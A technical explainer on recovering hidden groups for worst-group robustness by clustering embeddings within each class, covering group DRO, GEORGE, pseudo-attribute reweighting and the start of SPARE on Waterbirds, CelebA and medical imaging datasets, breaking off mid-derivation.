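# Finding hidden groups by clustering a model's embeddings when the spurious attribute is entangled with other variation

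## Hidden groups, spurious attributes and the idea of clustering within a class

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and some other property of the data that holds in the training set but may not hold elsewhere. Most photographs of seabirds show water, so a network trained to tell seabirds from songbirds can classify most photographs correctly by recognising water, but it then fails on a gull in a meadow. If every photograph had a background label, it would be fairly simple to give gulls in meadows more weight in training. These labels are usually missing, so clustering methods try to reconstruct them. They cluster the vectors that a trained network computes for the training examples, use the clusters as substitute background labels, and train again with more weight on clusters that are small or on which the network does poorly.

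### How 97% accuracy hides a failure

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the standard test case, a dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection, pasted them onto landscapes from another, and labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

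A ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of such data right while misclassifying every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The average weights each combination by its share of the training set, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. So 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers the average by about half a percentage point, and even zero accuracy would lower it by only 1.2 points.

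The problem does not show up in training accuracy either. The same network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56, but learned nothing from those 56 that carried over reliably to new ones.

### Groups and two training objectives

In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, which is correlated with the label in training but does not determine it. A group consists of the examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Within a class, the majority group is the one where the correlation holds, and the others are minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

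Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. One can write that average as a sum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

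Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $n_g$ the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ the average loss inside it. Waterbirds on land enter the sum with a weight of 0.012. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) puts a maximum where ERM has the weighted sum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The name comes from the more general idea of minimising the worst loss over a set of possible test distributions. If that set contains every mixture of the groups, a single group always has the worst loss, so the objective is the maximum of the group losses. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. Whenever it draws an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and scales the training step by the group's weight. Groups whose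 loss stays high therefore gain influence over training.

Changing the objective is not enough by itself. A large network can reach nearly zero loss on every training image, which makes both the average loss and the worst group's loss nearly zero, so the two objectives barely differ. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a penalty on large weights strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training image, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO on CelebA, and 21.3% and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, to put more emphasis on small groups because they overfit more, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

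A simpler alternative keeps the average loss but draws examples from every group equally often. After tuning, Sagawa and colleagues got 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds this way, against 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the method got only 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Both kinds of retraining recur in the clustering methods, and both require a group label for every training example.

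### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which may affect a model's training, its performance and patient outcomes. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct diseases, and a model can do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high.

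Their most striking example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a chest X-ray model of a published type and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The model tended to miss untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

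Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subsets automatically. They ran k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, on the network's internal features for all test images of one class, then compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. This worked quite well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one. It did not work well on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The model was clearly worse at detecting degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but the clusters barely separated those cases, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. The researchers note that the method is limited by the difficulty of separating the important subsets in the feature space.

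### Six datasets

Most of the evidence on clustering methods comes from six image datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Variation inside a class | What is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images; also landbirds on water, 5% of their class |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Male or female | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images |
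| Undersampled MNIST (U-MNIST) | Handwritten digit below 5, or 5 and above | The digit itself | The 8s, about 1.2% of their class |
| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | A coloured patch in the picture; whether the diagnosis took a biopsy | No benign group is very rare: about half lack a patch, and about 23% needed a biopsy |
| Colored MNIST | One of five pairs of digits | Colour of the digit | The 0.5% of images without the usual colour of their class |
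| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background, and an object beside the car | Cars whose background and object both point to the other class |

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) made U-MNIST by removing 95% of the 8s from MNIST. The dataset has a rare digit but no spurious attribute in the strict sense, which is why the paper uses the term "subclasses" where others use "groups". In ISIC, the paper's medical dataset, many benign images contain a patch that makes them very easy to classify. An ERM model therefore reached an AUC of 0.957 overall, but only 0.922 on benign images without a patch and 0.875 on those that had needed a biopsy.

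The versions of Colored MNIST and UrbanCars described here come from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Colored MNIST is an extreme case because only about 250 of its 50,000 training images have an unusual colour, or about 50 per class spread over four colours. ERM scored 0.0% on the worst group. UrbanCars has two spurious attributes: an urban or country background, and either a fireplug and stop sign or a cow and horse. Each class therefore has four groups, and a method that finds only one of the attributes can increase reliance on the other.

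Several of these datasets are artificial. Researchers chose the spurious attribute in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, made it easy to see, and set how rare the exceptions would be. Success on these datasets is weaker evidence than success on CelebA or ISIC, where the attributes came with the photographs. The artificial datasets are still used. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, and also on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

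### The pipeline

The methods share four steps.

1. Train a network on the class labels and compute a vector for every training example. This is either the embedding, usually the vector just before the last linear layer, or the network's output.
2. Cluster these vectors separately inside each class.
3. Treat each cluster as if it were a group.
4. Retrain, with group DRO or with resampling, so that small or badly served clusters count for more.

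GEORGE (Sohoni et al.) clusters the features of a fully trained network, while SPARE (Yang et al.) clusters the outputs of a network that has often been trained for only one or two epochs (passes through the training data).

The pipeline depends on clustering inside each class. A network trained to separate classes tends to place them far apart, so clustering the whole dataset would probably just return the labels. If it returned the backgrounds instead, the water cluster in Waterbirds would hold roughly 1,060 waterbirds and 180 landbirds, and the land cluster 56 waterbirds and about 3,500 landbirds. Giving either cluster more weight would not change the mix of birds inside it, so the correlation between bird and background would remain as strong there. The majority would also dominate each cluster's average, hiding the rare images. Once the data are split by class, the land cluster among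 the waterbirds contains just the 56 rare images. This split needs no extra annotation, because the training set already includes class labels.

### Measuring a cluster against a group

When researchers have group labels, they can hold them back during training and use them afterwards to grade the clusters. Cluster precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the target group, and cluster recall is the share of the target group that falls in the cluster.

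Suppose a class has 1,000 images of waterbirds, 50 of them on land, and a cluster of 200 images contains 45 of those 50. The cluster's recall is 45/50, or 0.90, and its precision is 45/200, or 0.225. If retraining draws half of the class's examples from this cluster and half from the other 800 images, waterbirds on land rise from 5% of the draws to about 11.6%. A perfect cluster would raise them to 50%. Low precision weakens the correction, but it still goes in the right direction.

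Low recall causes a different problem. Suppose the cluster holds only ten images, all waterbirds on land, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.2. Half of the draws then come from those ten images, which a large network can memorise, and the other 40 waterbirds on land are in the big cluster, where they get the same low weight as the majority.

Real clusters look more like the 200-image one. On Waterbirds, every run of GEORGE produced a cluster with recall of at least 0.91 and precision of at least 0.19 for waterbirds on land. A random cluster would have a precision of about 0.05.

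Some evidence suggests that retraining can still help when the groups are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender. They also gave group DRO four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used gender and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender, and it was picked by a person who knew what to look for, which a clustering algorithm does not.

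### The split that matters

None of the four steps uses the spurious attribute. The clustering algorithm divides each class along whatever variation is large and well separated in the vectors, and the retraining step then uses that division. The waterbird class in Waterbirds, for example, contains gulls, pelicans, mallards and loons. Dividing it into seabirds and ducks would be sensible, but retraining on that division would do little for the 56 waterbirds on land. The pipeline therefore works only if the clusters separate examples by the spurious attribute, which depends on how the network has arranged the examples.

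Hidden groups may not form separate clusters in the embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a paradox in clustering embeddings to find failures, which is that training optimises deep networks to be invariant to nuisance variables, and this would remove the variation that clustering is supposed to pick up. The objection is weaker for a background that predicts the label 95% of the time, because the background is useful to the network and training encourages the network to keep it in the embedding. The objection seems to me much harder to answer for small differences in how a hospital acquires its images, which may predict nothing about the diagnosis and still degrade accuracy. Recorded metadata can't always be used instead. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also on medical imaging, notes that clinically important failures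 do not always line up with the metadata developers have.

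## Clustering the features of a fully trained model

Sohoni and colleagues found that the hidden groups within a class are often separated in the embedding. In ISIC, for example, benign lesions with a coloured patch and those without one occupy separate regions. Their method, GEORGE, turns such regions into clusters in several steps. A reviewer of their conference paper called this procedure "somewhat intricate" and asked how much the results depend on its details.

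### The algorithm step by step

The first network is an ordinary ERM model that trains to the end, which means 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues trained one version with standard settings and one with a strong penalty on large weights, and kept the version whose clusters had the higher silhouette score. For a single point, this score compares the average distance $a$ to the other points of its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the points of the nearest other cluster:

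$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and needs no group labels, though a high score does not guarantee that the clusters match the groups.

A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 dimensions, which GEORGE reduces in one of two ways. The first uses UMAP, an algorithm designed to map points into a few dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The second keeps only the "loss component", a single number per example that measures its distance from the network's decision boundary. GEORGE also uses the silhouette score to choose between the two methods. This led to two UMAP dimensions for U-MNIST and ISIC, and the loss component for Waterbirds and CelebA. Using both together made the results worse.

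GEORGE then fits a Gaussian mixture to each class separately. A Gaussian mixture models the points as draws from $k$ bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. GEORGE assigns each point to the cloud that most probably produced it. It tries every $k$ from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score.

GEORGE then searches for small clusters that the mixture missed by splitting each cluster into five. A piece becomes its own cluster if it has a better silhouette score than the same points had in the original clustering and contains more than a small minimum number of points. Otherwise its points stay where they were. The minimum size matters because very small clusters make group DRO unstable. Sohoni and colleagues chose five by looking at plots of the clusters, without consulting the true groups. They skipped this step for the loss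 component because splitting a one-dimensional cluster tended to produce strange cuts inside an interval. So on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with a classic spurious attribute, GEORGE only fits a mixture to a single number per image.

Finally, GEORGE trains a new network of the same design with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on a validation set. The whole procedure takes two to three times as long as ordinary training. On Waterbirds, ERM took 90 minutes, clustering one minute and group DRO 91 minutes.

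### Why k-means missed small groups

Sohoni and colleagues started with plain k-means and Gaussian mixtures. They saw in plots that both methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious problem because small clusters are often the rare groups on which the network does badly.

The k-means objective explains much of this. The algorithm places its centres so as to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, so it gains little from giving a centre to a few points. As an illustration, suppose a share $p$ of a class is a minority group whose centre lies a distance $d$ from that of the majority. Suppose also that all images vary in some unrelated way, such as the bird's pose, along a perpendicular direction with standard deviation $\sigma$. With two centres, k-means can split the class by group or cut it in half by pose. These options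 lower the average squared distance by

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)\,d^2}_{\text{split by group}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2\approx 0.64\,\sigma^2}_{\text{split by pose}}$$

If the groups are equally large, the split by group scores better once $d$ exceeds about $1.6\sigma$. The threshold rises to $3.7\sigma$ for a minority of 5%, like the waterbirds on land, and to $7.3\sigma$ for the 8s in U-MNIST, which make up 1.2% of their class. A group can therefore be far from the others and still not get its own cluster, because splitting the majority along its ordinary variation scores better. Gaussian mixtures have a similar bias. They maximise a likelihood to which each point contributes one term, so describing the majority better can raise it more than giving the minority its own component.

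Adding centres helps find the minority because each further split of the majority improves the clustering objective less than the one before, so eventually the next centre is best placed on the minority. But a large fixed $k$ also breaks the majority into meaningless fragments, and group DRO may then upweight whichever fragment happens to have the highest loss. GEORGE compromises between missing the minority and fragmenting the majority by splitting into five and then applying a silhouette filter.

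### The loss component

For a task with two classes, the last layer of the network computes a score $w^\top v+b$ from the embedding $v$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. The loss component is the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to this boundary:

$$u(v)=\frac{w^\top v}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

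For a positive example, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-(\lVert w\rVert u+b)})$, which decreases as $u$ increases. Clustering a class by its loss component therefore amounts to sorting its examples by how confidently the network classifies them. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this does little more than pick out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong, and call it a crude but effective heuristic for tasks where a spurious attribute makes the network fail far more often on the rare groups.

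The justification for clustering starts from the accuracy gap between groups. The network's prediction depends only on the embedding, so if two groups of a class had identical distributions there, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies some separation. For example, if two groups are the same size and the network is 90% accurate on one and 60% on the other, then $0.9/1.5=60\%$ of the correctly classified examples come from the easier group and $0.4/0.5=80\%$ of the mistakes come from the harder group. So splitting the class into correct and incorrect predictions gives a rough version of the true groups.

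The argument is weaker when the harder group is rare. If the two accuracies stay the same but the harder group is only 5% of the class, its misclassified examples make up 2% of the class and the other group's make up 9.5%, so only 17% of the mistakes come from the harder group.

It also applies only to examples where the gap exists. Sagawa and colleagues found that a standard ERM network fits every training image in Waterbirds, so those images can't be split into successes and mistakes. The strongly regularised network probably works better here because the rare images stay on the wrong side of its boundary or close to it. Sohoni and colleagues report that stronger regularisation pushes examples further apart along the loss direction and improves the clusters, and they used the strongly regularised network for both Waterbirds and CelebA.

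### A model of how hidden groups arise

The theory behind GEORGE assumes a model of how the data are generated. Each example has attributes $\vec Z=(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)$, each equal to −1 or +1, and every combination of values is a group. The class label is a function of $\vec Z$ that may not depend on every attribute, and the attributes it doesn't depend on create the hidden groups. Each attribute $Z_i$ has a numerical feature $V_i$, which has a Gaussian distribution given $Z_1,\dots,Z_i$. A fixed function $g$ maps the features to the observed input, such as an image.

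Within this model, Sohoni and colleagues construct an example with two features in which ERM fails almost completely. The majority groups are centred at $(4,4)$ in the positive class and $(-4,-4)$ in the negative class, and the minority groups at $(-4,2)$ and $(4,-2)$ respectively. The second coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart, while the sign of the first coordinate agrees with the class only in the majority groups. Let $\alpha$ be both the minority's share of each class and the standard deviation of every group.

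As $\alpha$ shrinks, a linear classifier trained with ERM and a limit on its weights comes to add the two coordinates, because this puts the majority groups as far as possible from the boundary. The positive minority then scores $-4+2=-2$ and is misclassified. Group DRO instead finds the direction $(-1,4)$, which gives both positive groups a score of 12 and both negative groups −12. In the limit, worst-group accuracy goes to 0 for ERM and to 1 for group DRO.

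The example shows that group labels can be decisive, but its groups are very easy to cluster. The two groups of each class lie more than eight units apart and shrink towards single points, so the example does not test what happens when groups overlap.

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from "inherent hardness", which they define as the lowest worst-group error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. If benign lesions without a patch look like malignant ones, neither giving them more weight nor having perfect group labels will help.

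### The guarantee and its conditions

The theory then asks how well one can estimate each group's loss without group labels. Even with unlimited data, one cannot always tell which group an individual example belongs to, since the groups may overlap. Lemma 1 gets around this by weighting examples instead of assigning them. To estimate the loss of group $c$, take every example of the class that contains $c$ and weight it by

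$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid z=c)}{p(x\mid y)}=\frac{P(z=c\mid x,y)}{P(z=c\mid y)}$$

The second form is the probability that this example belongs to $c$, divided by the share of $c$ in the class. In a class where 5% of the images are on land, an image with a 60% chance of being on land gets weight 12, and an image with a 1% chance gets weight 0.2. The weighted average of the losses is an unbiased estimate of the group's average loss, because multiplying by $p(x\mid z=c)/p(x\mid y)$ turns an average over the class into an average over the group. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The paper tests this on synthetic Gaussian data, where the error shrank as $n^{-0.5065}$.

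Lemma 1 assumes the true distributions are known, but in practice one has to estimate them. Another lemma shows that if the estimated distributions are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones (in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event), the estimated group loss is off by at most $3M\varepsilon/\hat\pi_{\min}$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\hat\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1.2% of the data, as waterbirds on land do, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about $250M$. An estimation error of just 0.01 would then make the bound exceed the largest possible loss, so the bound is useful for rare groups only if the estimates are extremely good.

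Theorem 1 combines these results. Let $R_{\text{robust}}(f)$ be the highest group loss of a classifier $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat f$ be the classifier that minimises the estimated version of this quantity. Then, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{robust}}(\hat f)-\min_f R_{\text{robust}}(f)\le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Group DRO with true group labels cannot in general improve faster than $1/\sqrt n$ either, so missing labels cost nothing in the rate. The result is attractive, but it depends on several conditions that GEORGE does not meet in practice.

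- Every group must have its own Gaussian distribution, different from all the others. If the waterbirds on land formed two clouds, or if they shared one cloud with some waterbirds on water, the theorem would not apply. Real groups do split: some runs on ISIC divided the images without a patch into several clusters.
- The clustering needs access to the true features $\vec V$, which means undoing the unknown function $g$. GEORGE uses the embedding of an ERM network instead, and how well this works depends on the network. On U-MNIST, a small convolutional network separated the digits within a class clearly, while a network made only of fully connected layers separated them much less. The loss component is a still poorer substitute, since one number cannot in general recover two or more features.
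- The method for estimating the mixture, which comes from earlier theoretical work, needs the true number of groups. It also needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension, a heavy demand for an embedding with 2,048 dimensions.
- Group membership must be soft, so that an example with a 40% chance of being on land counts partly towards that group. Sohoni and colleagues worked out a version of group DRO that accepts such weights, but in preliminary experiments hard assignment worked better, and all their reported results use it. Hard assignment gives up Lemma 1's unbiased estimate. An image with a 40% chance of being on land counts entirely as a water image.

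The theorem also requires a loss that changes smoothly, bounded weights, and separate data for estimating the mixture and for training the classifier, whereas GEORGE uses all the data for both. The reviewer who called the clustering intricate also wrote that the practical relevance of the theory was unclear. The theorem still shows that missing group labels are no obstacle in principle if the groups form distinct Gaussians in a known space. Whether a real network's embedding comes close to this has to be tested empirically.

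### Accuracy on four datasets

The table gives the average performance on the worst group, over ten runs for each dataset and five for CelebA.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST, accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, AUC on benign images without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
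| ISIC, AUC on benign images that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The Waterbirds figure for group DRO comes from the version Sohoni and colleagues presented in 2020, which has the same ERM and GEORGE figures for that dataset as the 2022 revision. All other numbers are from the revision.

GEORGE closes about 47% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 62% on U-MNIST and 27% on CelebA. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 94.6% on CelebA.

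Part of the improvement comes from stopping training at a better point, since GEORGE selects that point by worst-cluster accuracy and ERM by average accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sohoni and colleagues also chose the stopping point for both methods using the true groups of the validation set. ERM then reached 68.8% on Waterbirds and 46.3% on CelebA, while GEORGE reached 83.8% and 54.9%. So training on the clusters helps by itself, by about 15 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA.

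On ISIC, none of the methods made much difference. Even group DRO with the true patch labels did not meaningfully lower the training loss on images without a patch compared with ERM, so the clustering does not explain this result. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder, or that the network lacks the capacity to do better.

The CelebA results are more worrying, because Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE did poorly there even against two versions of group DRO that need no clustering. One used the classes as groups, and the other used random subsets of each class with the same sizes as the true groups. GEORGE's 13-point gain over ERM on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that the clusters had anything to do with gender. Much of the gain may come from group DRO treating blond and non-blond faces in a more balanced way, which it does with almost any grouping.

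### What the clusters contained

The clusters themselves support this reading. For each poorly served group, Sohoni and colleagues found the best-matching cluster and measured its precision and recall on the training images. The table gives values that the stated percentage of runs met or exceeded. The last column is the cluster's size, estimated from the other columns.

| Group | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall | Cluster size, share of class |
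|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST, the 8s | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 24% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 14% |
| ISIC, no patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ISIC, needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 27% |
| CelebA, blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 38% |
| CelebA, blond men, pretrained embedding | 6% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 4% |

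In the table, precision is between 0.54 and 0.99 on U-MNIST and ISIC, where GEORGE clustered UMAP dimensions, and the clusters are about as large as the groups or smaller. Recall for images without a patch is 0.59 only because GEORGE split that group into several clusters, which together contain more than 97% of the group with a precision above 0.99. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where GEORGE clustered the loss component, recall is high but precision is low. The cluster that should hold the blond men contains more than a third of all blond faces, and most of these are women.

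A one-dimensional measure of confidence would produce this pattern. Nearly all of the rare images lie near or across the decision boundary, so a cluster at that end of the scale includes them. But it also includes some pictures of waterbirds on water that are hard to classify, for example because the bird is small or partly hidden. The last row shows the effect of better features. Clusters of an embedding from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, were 93% blond men, and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.3%, close to group DRO with true labels.

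Wrong class labels cause similar trouble, because a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird also looks like a very hard waterbird. Sohoni and colleagues gave a fixed share of each group a wrong class label. GEORGE, slightly modified to discard small clusters, still improved on ERM by 3 points of worst-group accuracy on MNIST and by 0.04 in AUC on ISIC, as long as each class contained fewer wrong labels than members of its smallest group. They did not try this on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is 1% of the data, so even a low rate of mislabelling would produce more wrong labels than that group has members.

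### The cost of impure clusters

The earlier example of a 200-image cluster extends to a general formula, which is again an illustration and not a result from the paper. Suppose a minority has share $p$ of its class, and a class has two clusters, one of which has precision $P$ and recall $R$ for the minority. If retraining gives both clusters equal weight, the minority's share of the total weight becomes

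$$\frac12\left[P+\frac{p\,(1-R)}{1-pR/P}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the minority's share of the targeted cluster, and the second is its share of the rest of the class. For waterbirds on land, $p=0.05$, $P=0.19$ and $R=0.91$, so the targeted cluster holds about 24% of the class. Waterbirds on land make up only about 0.6% of the remaining 76%. Equal weighting raises the minority share from 5% to about 10%, compared with 50% for perfect clusters. For blond men, the loss component raises it even less, from 6% to just under 8%. With BiT's precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.68, the share reaches about 47%.

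Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on the worst cluster, but even then the minority's share of that weight cannot exceed the cluster's precision, which is 19% for waterbirds on land. Impurity also narrows the gap in loss between clusters, which group DRO uses to set the weights. Suppose waterbirds on land have an average loss of 2 and waterbirds on water 0.1. The targeted cluster then has an average loss of about 0.46 and the other 0.11, so the targeted cluster still gets the extra weight, but most of that weight goes to waterbirds on water. Because the targeted cluster still has the higher loss, even quite impure clusters can help, which fits with GEORGE's gain of 13 points on Waterbirds.

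However, the arithmetic does not fully predict accuracy. In the 2020 version of the paper, Sohoni and colleagues reported a precision of only 0.15 and a recall of 0.98 for blond men with the pretrained embedding, but a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, as good as that of group DRO with true labels. This may be because the table describes a single cluster, while GEORGE finds several in each class, and another cluster with fewer but purer examples may account for much of the accuracy.

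### Weighting clusters by size and loss

The second half of the pipeline can also change. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, describe a simpler relative of GEORGE. They train an ordinary network for 100 epochs, run k-means with eight clusters on its features, and treat the clusters within each class as "pseudo-attributes", stand-ins for the unknown spurious attribute. They then train a second network in which every example of cluster $k$ has the weight

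$$\omega_k=\frac{L_k}{N_k}$$

where $L_k$ is the current average loss of the cluster and $N_k$ its size. The method updates these weights as a running average throughout training. Adding up the weights of all $N_k$ examples gives a total of $L_k$ for the cluster, however large or small it is. A cluster of 50 images therefore has twice the total weight of a cluster of 950 images if its average loss is twice as high. Under ERM, the larger cluster would have 19 times the weight of the smaller one.

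Seo and colleagues tested the loss and size parts of the formula on CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 41.0% with no weighting, 57.4% with weights based on loss alone, 76.6% with size alone, and 82.5% with both, so size mattered much more than loss. Group DRO with true gender labels reached 87.9%. Seo and colleagues consider the loss-only version closely related to GEORGE, but it is an imperfect stand-in because GEORGE uses group DRO, whose weights build up over training.

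They also ran GEORGE in the same setting, where it averaged 65.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. The methods' results probably differ partly because they cluster different inputs. The version of GEORGE that Sohoni and colleagues ran on CelebA kept only the loss component, which discards most of what the network has encoded about gender. Seo and colleagues cluster the features, and in their plots of these features, faces with the same hair colour and gender lie close together. But Seo and colleagues also used a smaller network with different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clustering input.

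Seo and colleagues made a broader comparison on CelebA, which shows how much of the improvement does not come from the clusters. They used each of 26 facial attributes in turn as the label, again with gender as the spurious attribute, and averaged the worst-group accuracy across the 26.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy, 26 labels | Blond hair as label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.8% | 41.0% |
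| GEORGE | 50.4% | 65.5% |
| Class weighting, no clusters | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Pseudo-attributes | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO with true gender labels | 68.0% | 87.9% |

Class weighting, which only gives more weight to the rarer class, beat GEORGE on average. Clusters add little for labels such as pale skin, where they reached 88.6% and class weighting alone reached 85.4%, but for blond hair they add 29 points over class weighting. Any claim that clustering has found a spurious attribute on CelebA should therefore come with a class-weighted baseline. Heavy makeup is hard for every method. GEORGE reached 9.1%, ERM 17.4% and pseudo-attributes 39.8%. Group DRO reached only 21.4% even with true gender labels, so bad clusters alone do not explain the poor results.

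The gain from pseudo-attributes was smaller on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.4%, while group DRO with true labels reached 80.8%. One likely reason is that giving the 56 waterbirds on land their own centre reduces the k-means objective only slightly.

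## Clustering a network's outputs early in training

By the time GEORGE clusters a ResNet-50's features, the network has usually fitted even the rare training images. SPARE ("separate early and resample") clusters before that happens. Yang and colleagues base this choice on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If the spurious attribute is the simplest thing that predicts the label, it should dominate the network's output before the network memorises the exceptions. They prove a version of this for a small network and simplified data.

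### A network that starts out linear

In this theory, every input is the sum of three vectors:

$$x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i$$

The vector $v_c$ is the core feature of class $c$, $v_s$ is the example's spurious feature, and $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each example. For a gull over the sea, $v_c$ would represent "waterbird" and $v_s$ would represent "water". All core and spurious vectors are mutually orthogonal. The two classes have labels $+1$ and $-1$. The network has one hidden layer and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error.

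Such a network can represent very complicated functions, but it doesn't do so at first. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that its outputs initially stay close to those of a linear model trained on the same data. The proof requires the width of the hidden layer and the number of training examples to be at least about $d^{1+\alpha}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The agreement lasts for roughly $d\log d/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is long enough for the linear model to converge if the data vary by similar amounts in all directions. The linear model's features are the input itself, a constant, and a term that depends on the input's length, so it can't capture most attributes that are non-linear in the input.

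In an experiment with 50 input dimensions, a network and a linear model had indistinguishable losses for 1,000 steps, after which only the network kept improving. Two networks with four hidden layers, one of them convolutional, also tracked a linear model for about 1,000 steps on small images of cats and horses. For deep networks, Hu and colleagues offer only experiments and a heuristic argument. Their one formal result on convolutional networks covers a single, infinitely wide convolutional layer without pooling. Yang and colleagues write that their theorems extend to deeper networks in the same way, but they prove only the two-layer case.

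### How quickly the spurious feature enters the output

Linearity makes the first training steps easy to calculate. The network starts with an output of zero on every input, so its error on example $i$ is simply the label $y_i$. While the outputs remain small, each step adds nearly the same update to the weights of the linear model, and after $t$ steps the weights are proportional to

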